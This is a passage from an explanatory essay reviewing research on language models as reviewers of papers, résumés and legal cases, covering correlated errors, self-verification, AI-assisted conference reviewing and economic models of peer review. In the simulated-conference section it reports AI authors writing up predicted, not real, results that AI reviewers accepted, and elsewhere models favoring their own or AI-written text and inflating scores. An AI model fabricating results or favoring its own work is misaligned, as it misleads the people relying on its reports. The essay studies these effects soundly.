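A newer test in law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even more agreement on wrong answers. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority didn't always choose it. The vote did worse than the best model partly because the models shared mistakes, and perhaps also because several weaker models could outvote the best one.

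Other recent evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The models tended to make different kinds of errors. On the coding tasks, for instance, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements.

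The models' errors may still have been correlated. If overlap means the percentage of all errors made by either model that both made, two independent checkers that each erred 20% of the time would overlap by 11%, so 16% to 21% could be more than chance. This overlap is compatible with the 60%, which describes only the questions that both models got wrong. Two models can make mostly different errors and still tend to give the same answer when both are wrong. The overlap was low enough that a second model should catch many of the first one's errors.

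### Checking a finished answer

A reviewer usually sees the author's answer before forming its own, which might make the problem better or worse. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh session, judged whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers, about the same as the 70% in the example above.

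The researchers then had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. Every model accepted its own errors more readily than the others', with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each error was. A model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

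When the model solved the problem again with the answer hidden, it made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. It helped more to turn the disagreement between two answers into a narrow question about the image and have the model answer it without seeing either answer. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the answer.

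The 71% shouldn't be applied directly to papers or court filings, because the models were small and, in a separate comparison, accepted wrong answers about medical images much more often than wrong answers about everyday images. The result does show that starting a new session doesn't make a model an independent reviewer of its own work.

AI review works better when the reviewer and the author are different models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of text problems. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept trying until a checker approved its answer. The improvement was largest when the checker came from a different model family than the model answering, and smallest when a model checked itself.

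Stronger models gained least from checking themselves, but this may be partly harmless, because many newer models already check their work while solving a problem. The Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, while some older models did so in 1% to 2%. A second check by the same model may find little because the first already caught the errors the model could find.

Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, where a model can test an answer against the terms of the problem, and less with factual questions. A claim about what a court decided is more like a factual question, so an AI reviewer should look up the decision rather than rely on memory.

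### Errors in longer documents

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to ordinary reviewing. The test used 30 documents, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently wrote them, and each contained five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%.

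This may be because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, rather than because it was independent. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone, and a cheaper model from another company did no better than the author model. Song also couldn't verify all the records of the same-model reviews, and excluded one set. A second opinion from a capable model still seems worth having, even if it is unclear why it helped.

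The errors in this test were planted, so they may not be the ones Claude Opus 4.6 tends to make itself. If it overlooks the same kinds of errors it makes as an author, it could miss a larger share of its own errors than of planted ones. Even the best pair of reviews missed 43% of the planted errors.

A reviewer can also miss errors because the author is good. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) gave the same AI checker math answers from progressively stronger models. The checker missed a larger share of the errors as the models improved, because the remaining errors were subtler. This would happen even if author and reviewer had nothing in common, so switching to another company's model wouldn't solve it. Human reviewers presumably have the same trouble with strong authors.

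### Résumés that models prefer

An AI reviewer can catch every factual error and still favor the wrong applicant because of self-preference, a model's tendency to rate text written by itself or a similar model above equally good text from others. Researchers noticed this tendency when they began using language models to grade other models. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognize their own writing, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favored its own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) describe this history in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* and test for the same tendency on résumés.

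One study used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human one, and chose between them.

The researchers measured bias as how often a model picks its own version minus how often it picks the other. After they controlled for features of the writing such as length and tone, the five larger models had a bias of 67% to 82%. GPT-4o's bias was 82%, which is equivalent to picking its own summary 91% of the time.

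The AI summaries may have been better in ways those controls missed. To check, the researchers asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. Three models still tended to choose their own summary when people preferred the human one.

It is less clear that the models were favoring themselves. When they chose between two AI summaries, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's, and Llama 3.3 had little preference. Measured against people's judgments, none of the three showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. A general liking for AI prose would explain most of these results. In that case, applicants wouldn't need to guess which model the employer uses, and those who write their own résumés would be hurt most.

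Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting by giving a model ten résumés, two versions for each of five candidates, and having it pick four. Across 24 occupations, candidates whose summaries were written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

The effect is probably smaller in actual hiring, because applicants also differ in experience and skills. And if every applicant used AI, nobody would gain an advantage from it. Still, ChatGPT showed a similar bias when it graded the Tilburg students' cover letters.

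Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut Llama's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's bias to 30%. Replacing those two models with coin flips would still have reduced it to 41%, so much of the improvement could come from added noise, which would also make the panel worse at recognizing a good résumé.

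### A simulated conference

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference to see how AI reviewers treat AI-written papers. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had an AI system write 100 more on the same topics. A second system, based on DeepSeek-R1, reviewed all 200. It played three reviewers, the authors responding to them, and the chair who weighs the reviews.

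The simulated conference accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94, but a paper needed a 6 to get in, so a small difference in scores had a large effect on acceptance.

The results in the AI papers weren't real. Running all the experiments would have taken too long, so the AI authors predicted the results and wrote them up. The AI reviewers still accepted most of these papers. A human who read only the paper might have missed the problem too. Catching it would have required a check such as asking for the data or running the code.

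The researchers also asked people to compare the 15 pairs of papers on the same topics where the AI reviewers' scores differed most. People preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33% of the time. This suggests that the AI reviewers were wrong about some of these pairs. But 15 pairs is a small sample, and such extreme cases don't show how often people and AI reviewers would disagree about ordinary pairs.

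Papers written by DeepSeek models also had an advantage when GPT-4o, Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5 reviewed them. As with the résumés, this looks more like a preference for AI prose in general than for a model's own writing.

Li and colleagues also found a bias that could matter even if no author used AI. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts, which are common in work on risks, bias or limitations, tended to get lower scores. After five rounds of revision, the simulated conference still rejected 5% of the human papers. ICLR's reviewers had given these papers only middling scores, but ICLR had accepted one of them.

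### Reviews that sound alike

One biased reviewer may not matter much if the others have different biases. Conferences ask several people to review each paper partly because one may notice a statistical error and another may know that somebody has already done the experiment. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that AI reviewers agree with each other too much to replace a group of human reviewers.

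The study used the real ICLR 2026 reviews, Pangram's labels showing which were fully AI-generated, and new AI reviews generated for 60 of the papers. Software turned each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then compared the lists to calculate a similarity score.

| Reviews compared | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews of different papers | 0.467 | 0.486 |
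| Generated reviews of different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Generated reviews of different papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 |
| Generated reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |

(In the first row, the human reviews include some that people wrote with AI help.)

The difference is small among real reviews and much larger in the simulation, probably because every simulated review was generated from the same instructions, while real reviewers use different models and prompts and sometimes add their own views. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the real reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. A conference that ran one official AI reviewer on every paper would look more like the simulation.

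Similar wording doesn't necessarily mean similar errors. Two reviews might follow the same template and find different flaws, or agree because they both found the same real flaw. The AI reviewers' scores are more worrying, because they had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. This means the AI reviewers mostly agreed about something other than what people were judging. But human reviewers also disagree with each other a lot, which limits how closely any reviewer could match them.

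Baumann and colleagues also compared how well average human and AI scores predicted ICLR's final decisions, using 8,015 papers that had received both kinds of review. The human scores ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, and the AI scores did so 71% of the time. But most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is more reliable than a single score. The people making the decisions had also read the reviews and may have trusted some more than others. So this comparison probably makes AI reviewers look somewhat worse than they are.

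Both this study and the simulated conference found that authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the research. If most AI reviewers share the same preferences, a change that raises one reviewer's score will often raise the others' scores too.

### Are real AI-assisted reviews kinder to AI-assisted papers?

Data from real conferences give a different picture of favoritism. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR and two other large machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text AI had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if that share was above 15%. The main results come from ICLR in 2024 and 2025, because ICLR also publishes the papers it rejects.

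These are the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to papers written with and without AI assistance, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Controlling for subject area barely changed this difference. On its face, this suggests that AI favors work produced with AI.

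The four averages come from different papers, so the researchers also compared the two ratings of the same paper for 10,945 papers that had received both a human review and an AI-assisted one. The AI-assisted rating was higher than the human rating by 0.24 points for human papers and 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers. The extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers had shrunk from 0.38 to 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant, though only narrowly (*p* = 0.058).

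Even the remaining 0.10 may reflect leniency toward weak papers rather than favoritism toward AI-assisted ones. AI-assisted reviews rated the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but rated good papers almost the same. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest.

Suppose AI-assisted reviews add 0.5 points to every weak paper and nothing to any strong one. If 60% of AI-assisted papers and 40% of human papers are weak, AI-assisted papers gain 0.30 points on average and human papers gain 0.20. This 0.10-point gap appears even though the reviews don't favor AI-assisted papers over human papers of the same quality.

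To test this explanation, Sharma and colleagues used one human review of each paper to measure its quality, then compared the other reviews of papers of similar quality. They found no significant extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers in any of the four quality groups. In one group, AI-assisted papers got a slightly smaller score boost than human-written papers.

They conclude that the apparent favoritism is spurious. They are probably right about most of it, but the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out a modest effect. The four groups together contained only 333 AI-assisted papers, 29 of them in the top group. In a different analysis, which compared ratings across papers, AI-assisted papers of middling quality were still rated significantly more kindly. The detection method also relied on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so some papers counted as human probably had help from other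 models. Such misclassification would make any real favoritism harder to detect.

Favoritism may not be the main concern. If AI-assisted reviews are too generous to weak papers, and weak papers are more often AI-assisted, more bad AI-assisted papers will be accepted even if reviewers don't favor them over other papers of the same quality.

The people making the final decisions at ICLR seem to have corrected some of this. Among papers with a middling quality score of 5, about 92% of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed with the final decision recommended accepting a paper that ICLR rejected.

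### When no person edits the review

People usually wrote the AI-assisted reviews in these data, and they may have ignored the model's assessment or used the model only to tidy up their writing. To see how AI would review alone, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from the 2025 conferences.

GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. At ICLR, its ratings were 2.25 points above human ratings for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 points above them for human papers. This 0.63-point gap is statistically significant and much larger than the 0.10-point gap among real reviews.

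But a reviewer that gives every paper the same score will always seem most lenient on the papers that other reviewers rate lowest. If GPT-4o had given every paper a 6.5, its scores would have been 2.35 points above the average human rating for AI-assisted papers and 1.38 above for human papers, a gap of nearly one point without any favoritism. Among accepted papers, where the human ratings were similar for both groups, the gap disappeared.

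This may also explain why simulations and field data give different answers. Simulations show what happens when nobody corrects the model, which is useful for deciding whether to automate reviewing completely. Field data come from people who use AI but remain responsible for the rating. The people in this study seem to have removed much, but not all, of the upward bias in GPT-4o's ratings. The simulated conference doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, since its reviewers scored AI papers higher than human ones. But those AI papers came from a system built to produce complete, polished papers, while the AI-assisted papers at ICLR came from authors of very mixed ability.

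AI isn't always more generous than human judges. When GPT-4o read the reviews of 230 ICLR papers and made the final decisions, it accepted 44, all of them among the 107 that the human chairs had accepted. The model was too strict in this task but too generous when it read papers, so its strictness depends heavily on the task and the instructions.

### Stronger authors and stronger reviewers

Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in these studies. The résumé experiments, the simulated conference and the GPT-4o reviews used models that are now several generations old, so the exact sizes of those biases are probably out of date. The tendency to give high scores lasted at least into the next generation. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's averaged 6.1, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers.

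Better models should catch more errors as reviewers, and Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at checking answers from other families. But AI authors are improving too, so they will make fewer errors, and the remaining ones are likely to be harder to find. If more accurate models continue to make more similar mistakes, using a different company's model as the reviewer will help less than it does now.

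These changes could cancel out. Suppose the share of papers with an error falls from 10% to 4%, while the share of errors that the reviewer misses rises from 20% to 50%. In both cases, 2% of papers get through with an error, but the reviewer catches 50% of errors instead of 80%.

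## Can AI reviewers do better than human ones?

An AI reviewer that catches half of the errors in a paper may still catch more than a human reviewer. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent papers with nine major planted errors to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On the first paper, the average reviewer found 2.6 of the nine. Training made little difference to how many errors reviewers found.

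Human reviewers also disagree about which papers are good. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees decide on the same 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Since the conference accepted fewer than a quarter of papers, this means each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with how often other researchers cited the work over the following years.

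So AI reviewers could make plenty of mistakes and still be an improvement.

### Claude against paid experts

The strongest evidence that AI reviewers can do better than human ones comes from King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 draft papers that professors had sent since 2019 to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives authors feedback before they submit to a journal. Specialists in each field choose the reviewers, who read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half. The service pays them well and tells them good work may lead to more assignments. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The study's 134 human reviews are probably much better than those a typical journal gets.

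Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same papers under two conditions. In one, it had only the anonymized paper and the human reviewers' instructions. In the other, it had a purpose-written prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company than Claude and so wasn't grading its own model family. It was given each pair of reviews twice, in opposite orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. Claude with web search won 132 of the 134 comparisons against human reviews. In the other two, the choice changed with the order, so neither review won, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). GPT-5.5 did not have the papers when it made these choices, but Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*,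 reports almost the same result from a later check that included them.

Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the AI review 26 times out of 30.

The sizes of the differences below come mostly from a Chinese news account of the study, Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026).

| | Human reviews | AI reviews |
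|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0 to 10) | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Rating for comments on sources | 4.7 | 9.6 |
| Rating for comments on figures and tables | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Checked claims that the paper contradicts | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Reviews with at least one such claim | 64% | 37% |

(The ratings are for the AI version with web search. The last two rows are for the version without it.)

Writing style doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 preferred the AI reviews, although the models in the résumé experiments did favor AI prose. When King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all the human reviews in its own style, keeping the arguments, the rewritten reviews still lost every comparison, and their average rating barely changed, from 5.93 to 5.87. Length doesn't explain the result either, because the AI also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. Claude probably wasn't remembering the published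 versions, since it did about as well on papers from 2025 and 2026 as on older ones.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, thinks a win rate near 100% should itself raise suspicion, but a review that is nearly always somewhat better by the judge's standards will win nearly every time. A high win rate shows that the judge's preference is consistent, but not that the judge prefers the right things. Erz also passes on other researchers' criticisms that the papers were almost all quantitative, that a language model drew up the areas for comparison, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The editors hadn't read the papers either, so they could tell which review looked more useful but not which was right.

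The check for false claims matters more because it doesn't depend on taste. A model split the reviews into separate statements and compared each one with the paper. It wasn't told who wrote them, and it marked a statement wrong only if something in the paper contradicted it. For example, a reviewer might say a paper has no robustness test when section 5 contains one. The model marked human statements wrong in 152 of 956 assessments, and Claude's in 57 of 1,039. People rechecked 90 of the verdicts and agreed with 87. The three they disagreed with had all counted against Claude.

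This is good evidence that Claude misread papers less often than well-paid experts did. But many of a reviewer's most useful statements depend on knowledge from outside the paper. An expert may know that the chosen method can't answer the question, or that specialists lost interest in the question ten years ago. Checking such a statement against the paper would rarely show whether it was right.

King and Worthington acknowledge that they didn't measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice ended up with better papers. They also didn't test decisions about publication, and rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. They note that the results may not hold outside the social sciences. They also worry that if everyone relied on the same few AI reviewers, research could become narrower and a few companies could gain a lot of influence over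 it. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, which is a conflict of interest, though a finding that AI beats its paid reviewers does little to help the service.

### The AAAI-26 trial

AAAI, the conference whose submissions doubled for 2026, tried AI reviewing on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Each AI review was clearly labeled, contained no score or recommendation, and came in addition to at least two human reviews.

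The system went through each paper five times, looking for problems with the story (how the paper frames its problem), the presentation, the experiments, the technical correctness and the significance of the contribution. It could search for earlier work and run code to test a formula. Then it drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered.

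Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires, about a third of them on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. They rated each review on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2, and the AI reviews did better on six. The largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). The AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria. They put too much emphasis on minor issues (0.38 points worse), contained more technical errors of their own (0.22) and made more unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't.

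Everyone knew which review came from AI, and people with strong feelings about it were probably more likely to respond. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps because these were the only reviews that couldn't recommend rejecting their papers.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers. A model had planted one error in each, and another model judged whether the review caught it.

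| Type of planted error | Caught by a simple prompt | Caught by the AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The 64% is hard to compare with the *BMJ* reviewers' 29% on their first paper because the errors and fields were so different. The differences within the table are more informative. The system was best at catching mistakes in the technical work and worst at catching errors about a paper's significance. Similarly, the most common complaint in respondents' written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging how novel or important a paper was.

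### Why the journal comparisons disagree

Two other comparisons from 2026, both summarized by King and Worthington, had conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues compared human reviews of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* with reviews by ChatGPT, and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors at a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written. The editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

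These results may conflict less than they seem. The first study looked at which points the reviews made, and the second asked editors how good the reviews were. A review can be clear and well supported, and earn a high rating, while raising the same few points as every other AI review. The choice of model and instructions also matters. In the AAAI test, a simple prompt caught 43% of the planted errors and the full system caught 64%.

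For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often important and backed by good evidence. Carnegie Mellon University reports on the study's companion page that GPT-5.2's full review was at least as good as the best human one for 48.6% of papers.

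The study also shows that any two reviewers mostly raise different points. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that the first one did, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of them. About a quarter of the AI's points had no close human counterpart. So a first AI reviewer gives an editor about as much new material as another person would, though a second copy of the same model would probably add much less.

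AI reviews seem broader than human ones partly because they are longer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns raised by human reviewers than a single person's review did, but the advantage largely disappeared after controlling for length.

The findings on accuracy are harder to reconcile. AAAI's respondents and the 45 scientists both found more mistakes in AI reviews than in human ones, while King and Worthington found the reverse, with about a third as many in AI reviews. Better models probably explain part of the difference, since King and Worthington used Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than the models in the other two studies. The studies also define mistakes differently. A criticism can be wrong without contradicting anything in the paper, for instance because it demands an experiment that wouldn't help.

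### Counterexamples in mathematics

In mathematics, people can often settle whether a criticism is right. For example, a single counterexample disproves a claim that every object of some kind has a certain property. A counterexample is usually much easier to check than to find.

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv and search for counterexamples. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) gives the results:

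| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major error (a central claim needs reworking) | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Gap in the wording, but the meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |

The 1.5% is only two papers. At the earlier rate there would have been about eight, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the drop, and the share of papers with no counterexample also rose a lot. Gehrunger thinks some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds, which fits what colleagues have told him. If so, AI review is working about as well as anyone could hope, because authors fix the errors before a human referee spends time on them.

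His other explanation is that a model may find it harder to spot errors in an argument that AI wrote, and more than a quarter of the newer papers acknowledge using AI. Even if authors are checking their work, the lower rate could exaggerate the improvement, because those who check with a similar model will remove the errors that GPT-6.1 Sol is good at finding and leave the ones it misses. The search also can't detect a broken proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists.

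Still, the model flagged about 39 of the older papers as having a major error, which many of their authors would presumably have wanted to know about.

### Choosing the better work

AI reviewers do worse at deciding which work deserves to be published or funded. Verma led a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 language-technology conference. Four accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted almost two-thirds. The conference itself accepted less than a quarter.

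The acceptance rate is high partly because nobody told the models how selective to be. A conference could fix that by accepting only the papers with the highest scores. But this works only if the scores rank the papers roughly correctly, and a model that accepts nearly everything may not distinguish much between them. In the ICLR data described earlier, the average AI score predicted the conference's decisions less accurately than the average human score did.

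*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of choice more directly by giving models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Newer models haven't closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

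With 92 pairs, coin flips would usually score between about 40% and 60%. So even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score somewhat below chance doesn't mean that a model reliably picks the worse proposal. The gap between these scores and 77% is less likely to be due to chance. But the labels are expert opinions, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to useful research.

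### AI as a judge in court

Experiments with judges give different results, because some legal questions have a correct answer under existing law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the human judges more than precedent did, and the reverse was true of GPT-4o.

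In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the same researchers used a case about a car accident, in which the main question was which state's law applied. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The 61 federal judges who had decided the case in an earlier experiment gave it about half the time.

GPT-5 was clearly better than the human judges at applying the rules consistently. Whether it would make a better judge overall depends on how much discretion people want judges to have. Some of the human judges may have misread the law, but others may have thought the correct rule gave an unfair result. The experiments also supplied a clear set of facts, whereas in real cases people disagree about what happened, and a judge may have to decide which witness to believe.

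### Finding an error and judging importance

The AI reviewers did best when they had to find something specific, such as a false statement, a missing reference, a counterexample or the rule that governs a case. An editor can check a specific criticism without trusting the reviewer. False alarms take some time to check, but a fairly unreliable reviewer can still be useful. If an AI reviewer makes ten criticisms and only three are right, the author can fix those three and explain what is wrong with the rest.

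An editor can't check a model's opinion about importance the way they can check an error it reports. If a model rates one paper as more important than another, the editor has to either trust it or form an independent opinion, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Running the model again doesn't help much, because it will tend to repeat the same opinion, whereas a second search for errors may find something new.

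Assessing novelty takes both fact-checking and judgment. Web search helps a lot with checking whether somebody has already published a result. Sina reports that in King and Worthington's study, Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources without web search and all of them with it. The researchers checked 651 references and found that none was invented. Deciding whether a new result is interesting takes judgment, because it depends on what people in the field already believe and what they might do next.

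AI reviewers can still judge some kinds of importance. The 45 scientists found that the AI's correct criticisms were more often significant, so the models could often tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. They seem to be worse at judging how much a paper would matter if it had no flaws.

Models can practice on the many problems in mathematics and coding whose answers a computer can check. They have much less to learn from when predicting which research will turn out to be important, because the answer may take ten years to arrive and people still argue about it. This may explain why models are worse at judging research than at mathematics and coding, though that could change.

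### Do better reviews lead to better decisions?

A review helps authors improve a paper and helps an editor decide whether to publish it. Turner (2026) argues in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that King and Worthington's results apply to the first job. He thinks an accountable person should still decide what a field ought to read.

A review that is excellent for the author can be nearly useless to an editor deciding which papers to accept. Suppose an AI reviewer makes ten accurate criticisms of each of 100 papers, and the journal has room for 20. Every author gets good advice, but because the best papers get as many criticisms as the mediocre ones, the reviews don't help the editor much in choosing between them. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) uses decision theory to make the general point that the value of an imperfect measure depends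 on what the decision maker wants to know and which actions are available.

At AAAI, 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. The AI reviews may have mostly confirmed what people already thought, or people may have ignored them. Nobody has shown whether the changed evaluations were better.

An experiment at ICLR used AI more modestly, to comment on reviews. Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes how James Zou and collaborators randomly provided this assistance on roughly 20,000 reviews. The AI might, for example, ask a reviewer to be more specific, and the reviewer could ignore it. In the published paper, *A large-scale randomized study of large language model feedback in peer review*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) report that 27% of the reviewers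 who received comments updated their reviews, and that the updated reviews were more informative. Again, this doesn't show that decisions improved.

Hiring has better evidence, because an employer can eventually see how a new employee does. Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants in the Philippines whom the AI interviewed were more likely to still be in the job after a month. But people made the hiring decisions, using the information the AI had collected.

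Journals have no equally good measure of success. Comparing an AI reviewer's recommendations with human decisions mostly shows whether it agrees with people, and the two NeurIPS committees didn't agree very well with each other. An AI reviewer that disagreed with a committee about a borderline paper might be right. Citations are an independent but poor measure, partly because papers in well-known venues attract citations whatever their quality. Errors discovered later are a better test, and they would favor the kind of reviewing that AI already does well.

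## Where do economic models say this ends?

AI lowers the cost of writing and of some kinds of checking, and what happens to review could depend on which cost falls faster. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat this as the central problem for the whole economy. They argue that the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling as computing improves, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. Verification then becomes the scarce input. An economy can produce any amount of plausible work, but it benefits only from the part that people can afford to check.

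This would explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, since a user can check each in seconds. Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, because a company can profit from releasing it unchecked while other people bear the risk. They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because experts learn by doing the junior work that AI now does.

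The argument assumes that verification will keep taking human time, which is already untrue of some checks, such as searching mathematics papers for counterexamples. Researchers have also built more specific models of scholarly publishing. Their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions, and none of them predicts when anything will happen.

### More submissions and noisier reviews

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, start from the fact that authors choose where to send their papers. Their simplest model has an elite journal with room for a fixed share of all papers, and a huge journal that publishes everything else. Each author has one finished paper and a rough idea of how good it is. Submitting to the elite journal has a downside, which includes the delay if it rejects the paper, and acceptance brings a reward. Reviewers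 give each paper a score equal to its true quality plus random error (the noise). The elite journal accepts the highest-scoring papers until it is full.

An author submits if the reward times the chance of acceptance is more than the cost. If the reward is worth five times the cost, everyone with a better than 20% chance submits. The others don't, which saves the journal a lot of work.

Noisy reviews weaken this self-screening. Suppose a mediocre paper has a 5% chance of acceptance when reviewers are accurate, so its author doesn't submit it. If careless reviewing raises that chance to 25%, submitting might be worthwhile. Researchers with excellent papers still submit, even though their chances are somewhat worse, so total submissions rise.

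More submissions can also make reviews noisier, because editors have to either ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less skilled ones. The extra noise in turn attracts more submissions.

The loop gets stronger when there are several elite journals, because a rejected author can try the next one and each attempt needs new reviews. Bergstrom and Gross describe an extreme case in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and can resubmit forever. Only researchers with the best papers submit, and all of those papers eventually get published. Reviewers reject papers that another journal will later accept, and these rejections serve only to discourage people with weaker papers from submitting.

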